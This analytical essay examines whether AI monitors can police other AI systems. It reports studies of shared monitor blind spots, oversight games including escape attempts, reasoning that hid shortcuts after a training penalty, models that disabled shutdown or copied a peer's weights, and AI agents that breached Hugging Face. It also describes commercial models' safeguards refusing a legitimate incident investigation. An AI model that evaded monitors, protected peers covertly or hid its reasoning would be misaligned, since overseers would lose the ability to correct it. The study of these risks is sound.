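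Gorbett and colleagues examined 15 freely available models from five families to see how often two models accepted the same false claim. For each model they trained a probe, a simple program that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether the model represents a claim as true. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly.

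This follows from their formula. If two monitors each miss 20% of bad acts and the correlation is 0.36, they jointly miss 9.8%. Cutting the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%, but cutting each monitor's miss rate to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%. A bank that replaced a good monitor with a worse one just because it came from another company could easily end up missing more bad acts. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026), which studies groups of monitors, likewise finds that better monitors agree with each other more, and that weak ones seem diverse largely because each is wrong in different places.

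So a sensible buyer would start with the most accurate monitors and then choose ones that make different mistakes. It would measure how often all of them miss the same acts, using examples like those it cares about, and repeat the measurement whenever a supplier updates a model. Choosing monitors from different companies is a poor substitute for this measurement. Gorbett and colleagues suggest a partial check for cases where nobody knows the right answer. For example, a tester could ask two models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, they must have made the same error. The check misses cases in which both models confidently choose the same wrong answer, and these are common among models that rarely contradict themselves.

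The greatest differences may come from monitors that aren't ordinary language models. Human reviewers were more independent of each other than Kohli's AI judges, but humans are too slow to read everything. Fixed limits on an agent's access, like those in Nvidia's platform, don't depend on anyone recognising misconduct. Bengio's Scientist AI might escape flaws caused by the usual training, but it would still learn from much of the same human text.

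### Wrong answers are not missed misconduct

Most of these studies measure only wrong answers to test questions, such as geometry problems, and not failures to stop a misbehaving AI. The danger could therefore be smaller or larger than their figures suggest.

One reason for optimism is that AI monitors don't have to decide by majority vote. If a company investigates whenever any one monitor raises an alarm, a few weak monitors can't outvote a strong one. On the Colombian law test, at least one of the models was right on 98.4% of the questions, far more than the majority vote achieved. But this approach also raises more false alarms. If three monitors each independently flag 1% of harmless actions, together they flag about 3%, so agents that take 10,000 harmless actions a day would trigger about 300 false alarms instead of 100. Kohli's judges disagreed on two-thirds of their sentence pairs,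 many of them deliberately hard, so investigating every disagreement would have been nearly as much work as checking every pair by hand.

Monitoring may also be easier than answering exam questions. An agent that deletes a log or copies a password leaves evidence that many different models could recognise, even if they couldn't do the agent's job. A developer can also train a monitor on examples of the misconduct it is supposed to catch. Most of the models in these studies had no such training.

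On the other hand, a test doesn't adapt to the model taking it, while a misaligned AI can look for acts that nobody will notice. The three monitors in the first example miss 5% of bad acts, but they would miss all of them if the AI acted only in their blind spot. An AI with the same base model as its monitors might find the blind spot especially easily, since its own judgment of what looks suspicious would probably resemble theirs.

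Models that make similar mistakes don't necessarily have similar motives. Two models that get the same law wrong may have nothing else in common, and two that are disposed to deceive their owners may get different questions wrong. The test results are good evidence that models from different companies can share weaknesses, but much weaker evidence for the critics' deeper fear that training has given every model the same bad motives.

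A better experiment would use planted misconduct. Researchers would assemble strong monitors from several developers, then give an equally capable AI full knowledge of how they work and weeks to search for harmful acts that none of them flags. The researchers would then add monitors from other developers and continue the search. If the AI kept finding a class of acts that every monitor missed, however many developers were included, optimists should stop treating competition between companies as protection against shared defects. If each new developer's monitors made such acts much rarer, until the search found almost none, critics should accept that monitors of that ability can compensate for each other's weaknesses.

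## Can an AI monitor detect misconduct, and will it report it?

A group of monitors with no shared blind spot can still fail if its members don't recognise misconduct, or if they recognise it but don't report it. A monitor that recognises 90% of bad acts and reports 60% of those will tell its owner about only 54% of all bad acts. The owner may struggle to tell which failure occurred, because neither raises an alarm, but the right remedy depends on it. A more capable monitor will recognise more misconduct, but if it is unwilling to report it, the extra capability only gives the owner false confidence.

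### When the watched AI is more capable

A monitor will often be less capable than the AI it watches. A developer checking its newest model has no better model to use as the monitor, and a company whose agents work all day may want a cheaper model to read everything they do. This gap matters less if judging a task is easier than doing it. Checking a finished sudoku takes a minute, though solving it may take an hour. Similarly, a monitor that couldn't do an agent's job can still see that the agent has emailed customer records to a stranger.

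Sabotage can reverse this advantage. An agent can hide a single flaw anywhere in 10,000 lines of code, so the monitor has to examine every line. Some harm is also invisible to anyone who doesn't understand the work. If a research agent deliberately picks the less informative of two reasonable experiments, only a good researcher would notice.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much a capability gap costs the monitor. One of the colleagues is Max Tegmark. They had language models play four games in which an attacker tries to get away with something and a monitor tries to stop it. From the results of many pairings, they gave each model a rating as an attacker and another as a monitor. The ratings work as they do in chess. If the attacker's rating is *A* and the monitor's is *M*, the monitor's chance of winning is

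1 / (1 + 10^((*A* − *M*)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the monitor has a 50% chance of success. Its chance falls to 24% if it is 200 points behind and to 9% if it is 400 points behind.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected a model's rating in a game to rise steadily with its general ability, except where the model is too weak to play at all or already plays perfectly, as a competent adult does at noughts and crosses. The rate of increase matters for policing because, if attackers' ratings rise faster with general ability than monitors' do, progress in AI favours attackers even when both sides always use the latest model.

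The last column of the table shows estimates of how often people would successfully oversee an AI whose general capability is 400 points higher than that of the monitor they start with.

| Game | What the attacker does | What the monitor does | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | secretly eliminates the other players | five players discuss and vote on who is guilty | monitors | 13.5% |
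| Debate | argues for an assigned answer against an opponent | judges which answer is right | monitors | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | hides a flaw in a program | inspects the program | attackers | 10.0% |
| Wargames | tries to escape from a fictional AI company | tries to keep it in | monitors | 9.4% |

At this gap, the monitors do badly in all four games. Their highest score is in debate, but it is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by tossing a coin. In the other three games, a monitor that played at random would almost never win.

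The trends are more encouraging for supporters of AI policing. In three of the games, monitors gain more from general ability than attackers do. Backdoor code is the exception, but more capable attackers did better there mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of less capable models. In the games the models actually played, the best attackers won little more than half the time against the weakest monitors. The 10% estimate comes from trend lines that Engels and colleagues assume will never level off.

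A company can use the differences between games to decide how its agents should work, favoring tasks in which a monitor starts with an advantage and gains more from each improvement in AI. For example, it could make its coding agents submit many small changes with a stated purpose instead of a few very large ones, so that each change would contain less code in which to hide a flaw.

### Chains of monitors

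People could also try to cross a large capability gap in steps, with a trusted AI checking a slightly more capable one, which would then check one more capable still. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose that a monitor has a 400-point advantage in the game over an attacker of equal general ability, and that each side's rating rises by one point for each point of general ability. Suppose also that people want to oversee an AI 800 points more capable than their best trusted monitor. In one step, the monitor is 400 points behind and has a 9% chance of success. With two steps, each is an even match, and the chance that both succeed is 25%. With four steps, the chance is 76% at each step and 33% overall. With ten steps, each is easier still, but all ten must succeed, and the overall chance falls to 23%.

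The estimates in the table already assume the best number of steps. Engels and colleagues show that a longer chain doesn't help at all if monitors have no advantage over an equally capable attacker and both sides' ratings rise at the same rate. A chain can therefore only extend an advantage that monitors already have. Developers would also have to succeed again with each new generation of AI. If they had a 90% chance each time and could never recover from a failure, their chance of still being in control after seven generations would be less than half.

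The chain also assumes that an AI that has been through oversight can be trusted to oversee the next one, even though catching an AI that cheats doesn't make it honest. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject this assumption.

These percentages are not forecasts. The models date from early 2025 or before and are far weaker than today's. The researchers told the attackers to deceive, so the games did not measure how often an AI would choose to. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a human programmer, and in the wargames another model made up the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. The debates assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other rather than collude against the judge. The more dependable finding is that a capability gap weakens oversight much more in some tasks than in others, so a monitor's success at one kind of policing does not show that it will succeed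 at another.

### Reading the AI's reasoning

A weaker monitor can detect misconduct much more easily if it can read the stronger AI's reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that would never find a hidden flaw in a program can still understand a chain of thought in which the stronger AI plans to insert one. But this works only while models write down what they are really doing.

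*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, so an engineer who looked only at the reasoning might have thought the problem was more than half solved. But the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention, which a monitor relying on the reasoning would have missed, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

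The penalty favored leaving shortcuts out of the reasoning, so the model could learn to do this without planning to deceive anyone. The accident is a mild example of the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares see in retraining an AI until an alarm stops. Most of the shortcuts still appeared in the reasoning, so the monitor would have been less effective but still useful.

Google cites the accident as a reason it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy preserves the evidence only if a developer follows it consistently, and accidents may be common. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed that it exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

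### Why the risk was low in the summer of 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which Mowshowitz discusses, argues in detail that misalignment in the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe. According to the report, the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that no one has noticed. It adds that Anthropic's precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe if misalignment did occur.

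The last of these claims is weakest when misalignment is pervasive and unknown, which is the case that matters most for AI policing because a monitor built from the same model might have the same defect. The report says that Anthropic is only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm in that case, compared with "likely" if it knows about the misalignment or if the misalignment appears only in certain situations. Anthropic included Claude's own review of the argument, but a flaw in Claude could affect that review too, so a review by outsiders is more informative.

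Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of METR, assessed Anthropic's account of misalignment risk in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

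The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. Those conclusions are unflattering to Anthropic, so its power to veto the review is little reason to doubt them.

If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, then Anthropic's monitors have not yet faced an AI that could do catastrophic harm if it got past them, and their record is weak evidence of how they would perform against one. The limits may also be disappearing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the danger from AIs that do AI research. It agreed that the mid-July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found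 it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Supporters of AI policing can reasonably answer that low risk is good whatever its cause, and that developers can use the time to improve their monitors, as Carlsmith hopes they will during the "sweet spot" he describes.

### Models that protect other models

A monitor may recognise misconduct and still not report it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested what eight models do when honest work would lead to another AI's shutdown. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

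Each model worked as an agent at a fictional company called OpenBrain and was given an ordinary office task, such as grading another agent's answers or clearing files off an old server. While doing the task, it learned what was at stake for the other agent. Under company policy, any agent scoring below 80% might be shut down, and the other agent's answers deserved a score below that. Or the server might hold the other agent's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would be lost if the model being tested followed its instructions.

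Nobody asked the model to protect the other agent. The model learned about their relationship from a record of 47 rounds of games that test trust. In the record, a cooperative partner had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 and an uncooperative one had 2.1.

The researchers looked for four kinds of misbehaviour: inflating the other agent's marks, switching off the shutdown mechanism, obeying the policy only when the company was said to be watching, and copying the weights to another server. Because a model might inflate marks simply because it grades generously, the researchers measured how often it did so when the policy didn't mention shutdown, and counted only the increase above that level.

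All eight models protected the other agent in some of these ways. In the most extreme results, Gemini 3 Flash switched off the shutdown mechanism for a trusted partner in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a partner's weights in up to 97%, according to the Fortune article *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Models also protected uncooperative partners, but much less.

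Most of the models acted covertly. On a scratch pad that the researchers said nobody would monitor, Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scores against protecting its partner. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do work that would get the other agent shut down. It called this "unethical" and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal. An open refusal by a monitor is much less dangerous than a false report, because the owner knows about the refusal and can give the job to a person or another AI.

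### Whether the effect is real

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication by a separate team, repeated part of the study with five of the models. In most scenarios, the models again protected trusted partners more than others. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original researchers ran Gemini 3 Flash again with the same set-up, they didn't get their published results either, perhaps because Google had changed the model or the service that runs it. The replication therefore supports the existence of the effect but not its size, and the 99.7% figure comes from the model whose results have been hardest to reproduce.

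The setting was also artificial, since real companies don't give monitors trust scores based on games the monitors have played with the AIs they watch. Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that models rarely schemed to save themselves from shutdown unless the prompt stressed how important their goal was, which real business prompts almost never do. Dawn Song, who led the research on protecting other models, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. But the prompts did include instructions to make a plan, keep working until nothing was left to do and not wait for permission, which might encourage a model to act on its own initiative.

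Some kinds of misbehaviour are better evidence than others. A careful human administrator with no loyalty to anyone might copy an irreplaceable file before deleting the original. Switching off a shutdown mechanism or marking a failed test as passed is harder to excuse.

A follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, made the setting more realistic by giving agents working servers and the ordinary software that companies use to run agents. Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied the weights in this setting too. In 16 runs, an agent inspected the file of weights and found that it consisted almost entirely of zeros, which could have revealed that the set-up was artificial, but the researchers saw no major change in behaviour as a result.

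A more important limitation for AI policing is that, in the standard version of the experiments, the monitor and the agent it judged came from the same model family, so that "Gemini Agent 1" judged "Gemini Agent 2". The main results are therefore most relevant to a company that uses one maker's models for everything. They are less informative about a bank that buys its agents from one supplier and its monitor from a rival.

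Another experiment on monitors produced a lower rate, though press accounts of it conflict. Researchers from Stuttgart and Oxford assigned agents to oversee another system and shut it down if necessary. AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), which relays a report in the German newspaper Bild, says agents tried to prevent their partner's shutdown in 38.3% of cases. One agent compared shutting down another system to murder if that system's memory or identity would be lost. But Stuttgarter Zeitung's interview with the Stuttgart researcher Thilo Hagendorff, *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026), says in its headline that the agents sabotaged their own shutdown, which would be a different finding.

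### Loyalty to AIs or reluctance to harm

These results may show only that the models are reluctant to harm a colleague, not that AIs will side with each other against people, which is what critics of AI police fear. In the replication, researchers replaced the other agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, and kept everything else the same. Across the four models tested this way, the human received about as much protection as the AI had. Song's team suggests that safety training may have taught the models too broad an idea of harm, though it also considers role-playing, patterns in the training data and a real motive to preserve other models.

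This is some comfort to people who fear an AI conspiracy, but an owner still can't rely on a monitor that lets off AIs it has dealt with before, whatever the reason. It also affects which remedies are likely to work. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) proposes hiding from a monitor which model it is judging. If models protect humans just as much, hiding the model's identity may achieve little, and it would probably be better to hide from the monitor its history with the watched AI and what happens to an AI that fails. Drexler's design, in which monitors have no memory of earlier cases and little contact with other AIs, would do much of this. But a capable monitor with access to company files may find this information anyway, as the models in the experiments did.

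The replication also tested whether the effect weakens as models improve. In five models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected others less, though the decline was uneven. More reasoning time made Gemini 3 Flash protect others more and GPT-5.2 protect them less. In OLMo, an open model, total misbehaviour hardly changed across three stages of training, but the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8% while the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. This is one small model, but as in Google's accident, visible misbehaviour declined while a less visible kind increased.

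AIs don't always take each other's side. *When AI Agents Clash* describes an experiment in which Anthropic put three Claude agents to work on the same software project. Each had orders to rewrite the program in a different language, and none was told about the conflict. The agents disabled each other's accounts and repeatedly shut down each other's programs. Anthropic called this a "multiagent turf war" (quoted in Slashdot's *AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage Each Other*).

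This could support Brin's argument, since it shows that even copies of one model will oppose each other when their tasks conflict. But the agents would have made poor police, because they quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, when each was only following its own instructions. A monitor this quick to assume malice would make many false accusations, and Brin's scheme has no court to judge them.

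Agents have also helped each other outside such experiments. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* reports that in the OpenAI incident, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had set up a message board without permission and took unauthorised actions to help one another. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports that METR has documented cases in which agents gave up their own chance of completing a task to benefit the group. These cases, and the secret messages that models can already send each other, make it easier to imagine a monitor covering up for the AI it is supposed to watch, though none of them involved such a cover-up.

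### A newer model that left the monitoring alone

The best recent evidence on the other side comes from Google, where Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage. Argon is much newer than the Gemini 3 models that produced the most extreme results in the experiments on whether models protect other models, so developers may have become better at preventing such behaviour.

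But the two sets of tests measured different behaviours. Google tested whether a model would sabotage monitoring, while Potter and colleagues tested whether a model would do its job honestly when that would harm a partner. A model could pass Google's test and still inflate a trusted partner's marks. Google was also testing its own product, and it reported that Argon had, in rare cases, tried to game its grading during training.

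In any test of willingness, a model may also behave well because it recognises the test. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Argon's good behaviour is therefore reassuring about models that don't notice they are being tested, or don't care, but less so about a model that hides its aims until it has power, as in Karnofsky's King Lear problem.

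### Results that should change minds

A useful test of monitors' ability to detect misconduct would repeat the oversight games with current models and real work, such as a month of changes to a large program, some of them sabotaged. Monitors from several earlier generations would inspect the same changes, with and without access to the agent's reasoning. If monitors a year older than the agent still caught nearly all the sabotage, without raising more false alarms than the company could handle, critics should accept that a moderate capability gap is manageable. If the share caught fell steeply with each older generation of monitor, or stayed high only when monitors could read the agent's reasoning, supporters of AI policing should stop relying on older or cheaper monitors.

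To test whether monitors will report misconduct, researchers could show monitors from several developers identical evidence of a theft by another AI, and vary only whether a report would lead to a warning or permanent deletion for the thief. The evidence would have to arrive during ordinary work, so that the monitors had little reason to suspect a test. If they reported the theft less often when deletion was at stake, even with no history between monitor and thief, they should not have the final say over other AIs. Equal rates of reporting over several generations of models would remove the critics' best experimental evidence that monitors protect the AIs they judge. It would not answer Yudkowsky's argument, which is about much more capable AIs.

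## Do defenders using AI keep up with attackers using AI?

A monitor that recognises an attack and reports it honestly protects nobody if the attack succeeds before anyone can respond. Defenders' chances depend on how capable their AIs are and on whether protecting something takes more effort than damaging it.

### The attack-defence balance

The attack-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given effort by an attacker. Suppose a gang spends an extra $1 million on breaking into banks, and the banks must spend $3 million to bring their risk back to its old level. The ratio is three to one against the banks. The banks can keep up if they have more than three times the gang's money and are willing to spend it. Karnofsky expects careful developers to be much stronger than careless ones, so he can accept a ratio well above one. But only money spent on defence counts. Suppose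 the careful side has nine times the resources of the careless side but spends only a tenth of them on defence. If the careless side spends everything on attack, the careful side will lose at any ratio above 0.9.

AI will probably make defence cheaper, but that won't favour defenders if it cuts the cost of attack by a larger factor. For example, if defence becomes ten times cheaper and attack thirty times cheaper, defenders who once had to spend as much as attackers would have to spend three times as much. *You don't understand the offense defense balance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that better defensive technology gives defenders the upper hand less often than people think. It calls a version of the view that cheaper defence favours defenders "naive defensive acceleration".

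Software is hard to defend because a single mistake can be enough to let an attacker in. Suppose a company's software has 1,000 such flaws, and its AI finds and fixes 99% of them, leaving 10. If an attacker's AI has a 10% chance of finding each remaining flaw, independently of the others, the chance that it finds at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If the company fixes 99.9%, only one flaw remains, and the chance of a break-in falls to 10%. The last nine repairs reduce the risk more than the first 990 did, and they are probably the hardest to make. The company also has to keep looking for flaws as attackers' AI improves. If a better AI has a 30% chance of finding each flaw, the risk rises to 30% with one flaw left and 97% with ten.

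### Why good AIs might lose

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argued that even powerful, well-behaved AIs would often fail to stop a bad one. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do roughly anything a person can.) One of his reasons is that destroying things is easier than protecting them. Michael Thiessen gives the example of an AI guarding a house in a forum post, *Michael Thiessen's Shortform*. The guard can't just wait for an attack, because another AI could cut off the power. To make the house completely safe, it would have to watch and control a huge part of the world outside. A homeowner might accept less than perfect safety and rely on a backup generator. But the example explains why people who want complete protection from AI imagine police with enormous powers.

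Byrnes also expects owners to restrict their AIs. An owner who can't be sure that an AI is trustworthy will sensibly require it to get permission before doing anything drastic, which an escaped AI doesn't have to do. This is a problem for Karnofsky, because the careful developers he wants in the lead are the ones most likely to impose this requirement.

The law may hold defenders back too. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, another essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an AI that does what its owners intend would have to stay within the law, because the owners would be liable for what it did. LeCun's "good AI" might therefore not be allowed to stop the bad one. For example, if a misaligned AI had copied itself onto thousands of private computers without permission, a defender would generally need a warrant or the computer owners' consent to enter them.

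Byrnes sees only drastic ways out. Somebody could forcibly prevent everyone from building AGI, or build friendly AIs that would defend the world without letting people correct them. Failing that, people could build a vast defence system after a catastrophe persuaded them they needed one. He thinks people are unlikely to do any of these, and that doing them badly could be disastrous.

Owners' caution and the law are human choices, so a government that foresaw the danger could change them. It could give a defensive AI advance permission to act in defined emergencies, as it already lets fire crews break down doors. The natural advantage of attack would be harder to change, and its size depends on what the defender is protecting.

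### What defenders have that attackers lack

Optimists answer that defenders can look for flaws before attackers do. A software company has the source code its programmers wrote, while an attacker often has only the finished program. The company can use AI to find and fix flaws in the code before releasing the software. This advantage is smaller for open-source software, since anyone can read the code, but maintainers can still use AI to check each change before publishing it.

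Shared blind spots also help defenders who search first, even though they make extra monitors useless when every monitor overlooks the same misconduct. If a defender and an attacker use the same AI, the attacker will overlook most of the flaws that the defender overlooks. In the example above, each of the ten remaining flaws might then have a 1% chance of discovery instead of 10%, which would cut the risk of a break-in from 65% to about 10%. The benefit lasts only until the attacker gets a newer model with different blind spots, so defenders need to get each new model first and search again with it.

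An attacker needs only one way in, but usually has more steps to take after that before causing serious harm. The defender needs to notice only one of those steps, provided that someone acts on the alarm. If there are five steps and the defender has a 20% chance of noticing each one, the attacker completes all five unnoticed 33% of the time. If the defender's chance is 50%, the figure falls to 3%.

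Misaligned AIs may also attack too early. The essay on the multipolar world notes that an AI that expects its developer to shut it down could reasonably prefer a small chance of a successful takeover to certain defeat, and that an AI might overestimate its strength. Defenders could learn a lot from failed attacks, although a more patient AI would not attack so early.

### A hardened network that fell in every run

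The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Unlike in the institute's earlier tests, the builders left no route in for the models to find. They gave each model only an objective, which was to take control of the network's research section.

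*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. The figures below come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
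| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In one run GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, which would still be alarming for a network built to resist attack. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". No model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

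*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists reasons for caution. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off. The network was small, lacked the cloud services that most organisations use and ran software without the latest patches. An important Windows security feature was also off, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. But better tools, a bigger budget or a human helper could have made the models more dangerous.

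The most important limitation for AI policing is that no person or AI was looking for intruders or responding to them, although the network's machines had automatic protection. The test therefore measures the strength of the attack but provides little evidence about the balance between attack and defence. The median run lasted 15 hours, which might give a competent defender plenty of time to notice something, but Astra might have attacked more quietly if it had expected a defender.

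The low price also matters less than it first seems. An attacker with $1 million could pay for about 6,000 runs at $168 each, but the network's owner could pay $168 to have the model attack first, then fix the weaknesses it exploited. Cheap attacks are worst for organisations that never test themselves or that take months to fix what they find.

Targets outside the simulation were harder. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes testing the model on real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% on hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". The best-protected systems may therefore still be safe from Astra, but the gains over Sol suggest that their owners shouldn't count on this for long.

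### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI attackers faced AI defenders outside a simulation. OpenAI agents taking part in an internal cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. Over a weekend, they reached several of its internal systems and obtained some internal data and passwords. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI models sorted through the company's security records and connected the signals that revealed the break-in. Other AI agents then worked through a log of more than 17,000 events to establish what the attackers had done, which data they had touched and which of their actions were decoys. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

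The investigators had first sent the log to leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. So the investigators ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers. Anyone can download its weights, so no supplier could refuse the work, and the stolen passwords in the log stayed on the investigators' computers. Hugging Face noted that the attacker had been "bound by no usage policy". It said this was not an argument against safeguards, but advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

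This is a small-scale example of Byrnes's worry about restrained defenders, except that the defenders' suppliers imposed the restraint instead of the owners or the law. It also complicates proposals to restrict freely available models. Such a restriction might keep those models from some attackers, but here it would have taken away the model the defenders used.

Supporters of AI policing can fairly point out that the AI defence detected an attack moving at machine speed and helped people understand it quickly. But it didn't keep the attackers out or identify them. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days after the public disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face is also unusually good at AI. A hospital might not have had the computers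 or staff to run a large model during an emergency.

Better monitoring at OpenAI might have made all this unnecessary. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI argues that its product guardrails would have classified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had an adequate monitor but had not used it on the test. OpenAI also said in August that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

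### Giving defenders the best models first

A developer can avoid some of this trouble by deciding in advance who counts as a defender. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies and maintainers of important software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. On 1 September OpenAI announced a comparable plan to release Astra widely but at first give only trusted testers its strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI said that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which a model meets if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

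How much this helps depends on how long the defenders' lead lasts. In 2025 AISI found that freely downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones, and its later tests of cyber skills showed smaller gaps. It cautioned that downloadable models might take longer to match the most recent advances. In late August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes that window as a matter of months.

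Defenders need that window to install patches as well as to find flaws. Suppose they have a five-month lead and spend the first month finding a flaw and writing a patch. If half of the organisations that still need the patch install it each month, about 6% (625 out of 10,000) will still be exposed when attackers catch up. Huang's cybersecurity analogy, in which companies share every patch, works best when companies also install the patches promptly.

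Early access can also fail if someone steals the model, or if a rival developer releases an equally capable one without waiting. The race makes such a release more likely.

### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already told the US government, and they are keeping their methods secret. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers, don't have these weaknesses. Both now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

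As far as is publicly known, defenders found these weaknesses first, which supports the optimists. The companies test for such abilities before release partly because, in their words, "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act". If they had stopped looking, someone else might have found the weaknesses and kept them secret.

But the defenders were also lucky that a replacement was ready, because cryptographers had spent years preparing the new standards for a different reason. Even so, two of the world's best-equipped AI companies need months to switch, and many organisations will need longer. Two companies made such discoveries within a few months, so a third could too, and in the statement's words, "American labs are not the only research labs". If the weaknesses affect encryption, anyone who has stored old encrypted messages may eventually be able to read them, and no later repair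 will prevent that.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes a less urgent discovery that Anthropic had made in July. Its researchers used Mythos Preview to find a weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which affected no system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already replacing its old methods and can drop the weak candidates now. The exception, he said, was that AI might undermine all the hard problems on which such methods depend. Finding the weaknesses before attackers did would then be little help, since defenders would have nothing to switch to.

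### Repairs that cause damage

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports an argument made in September by Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker's AI gets clear feedback, because a break-in either works or fails. A defender's AI often gets no clear feedback, since a quiet network may be safe or may contain an undetected intruder. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, but a defender works on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. So a person has to weigh each of the defender's actions and take responsibility for it. Chismon cited a maxim of the security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers face only technical problems and defenders only political ones.

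Repairs can cause serious harm even when no attacker is involved. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 90 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

If an AI defender acts on 1,000 alarms a year and 1% of its actions wrongly shut down something important, it will cause ten outages a year. If it also prevents two break-ins, the company's directors may well want a person to approve each action, even though an attacker can then continue until that person responds.

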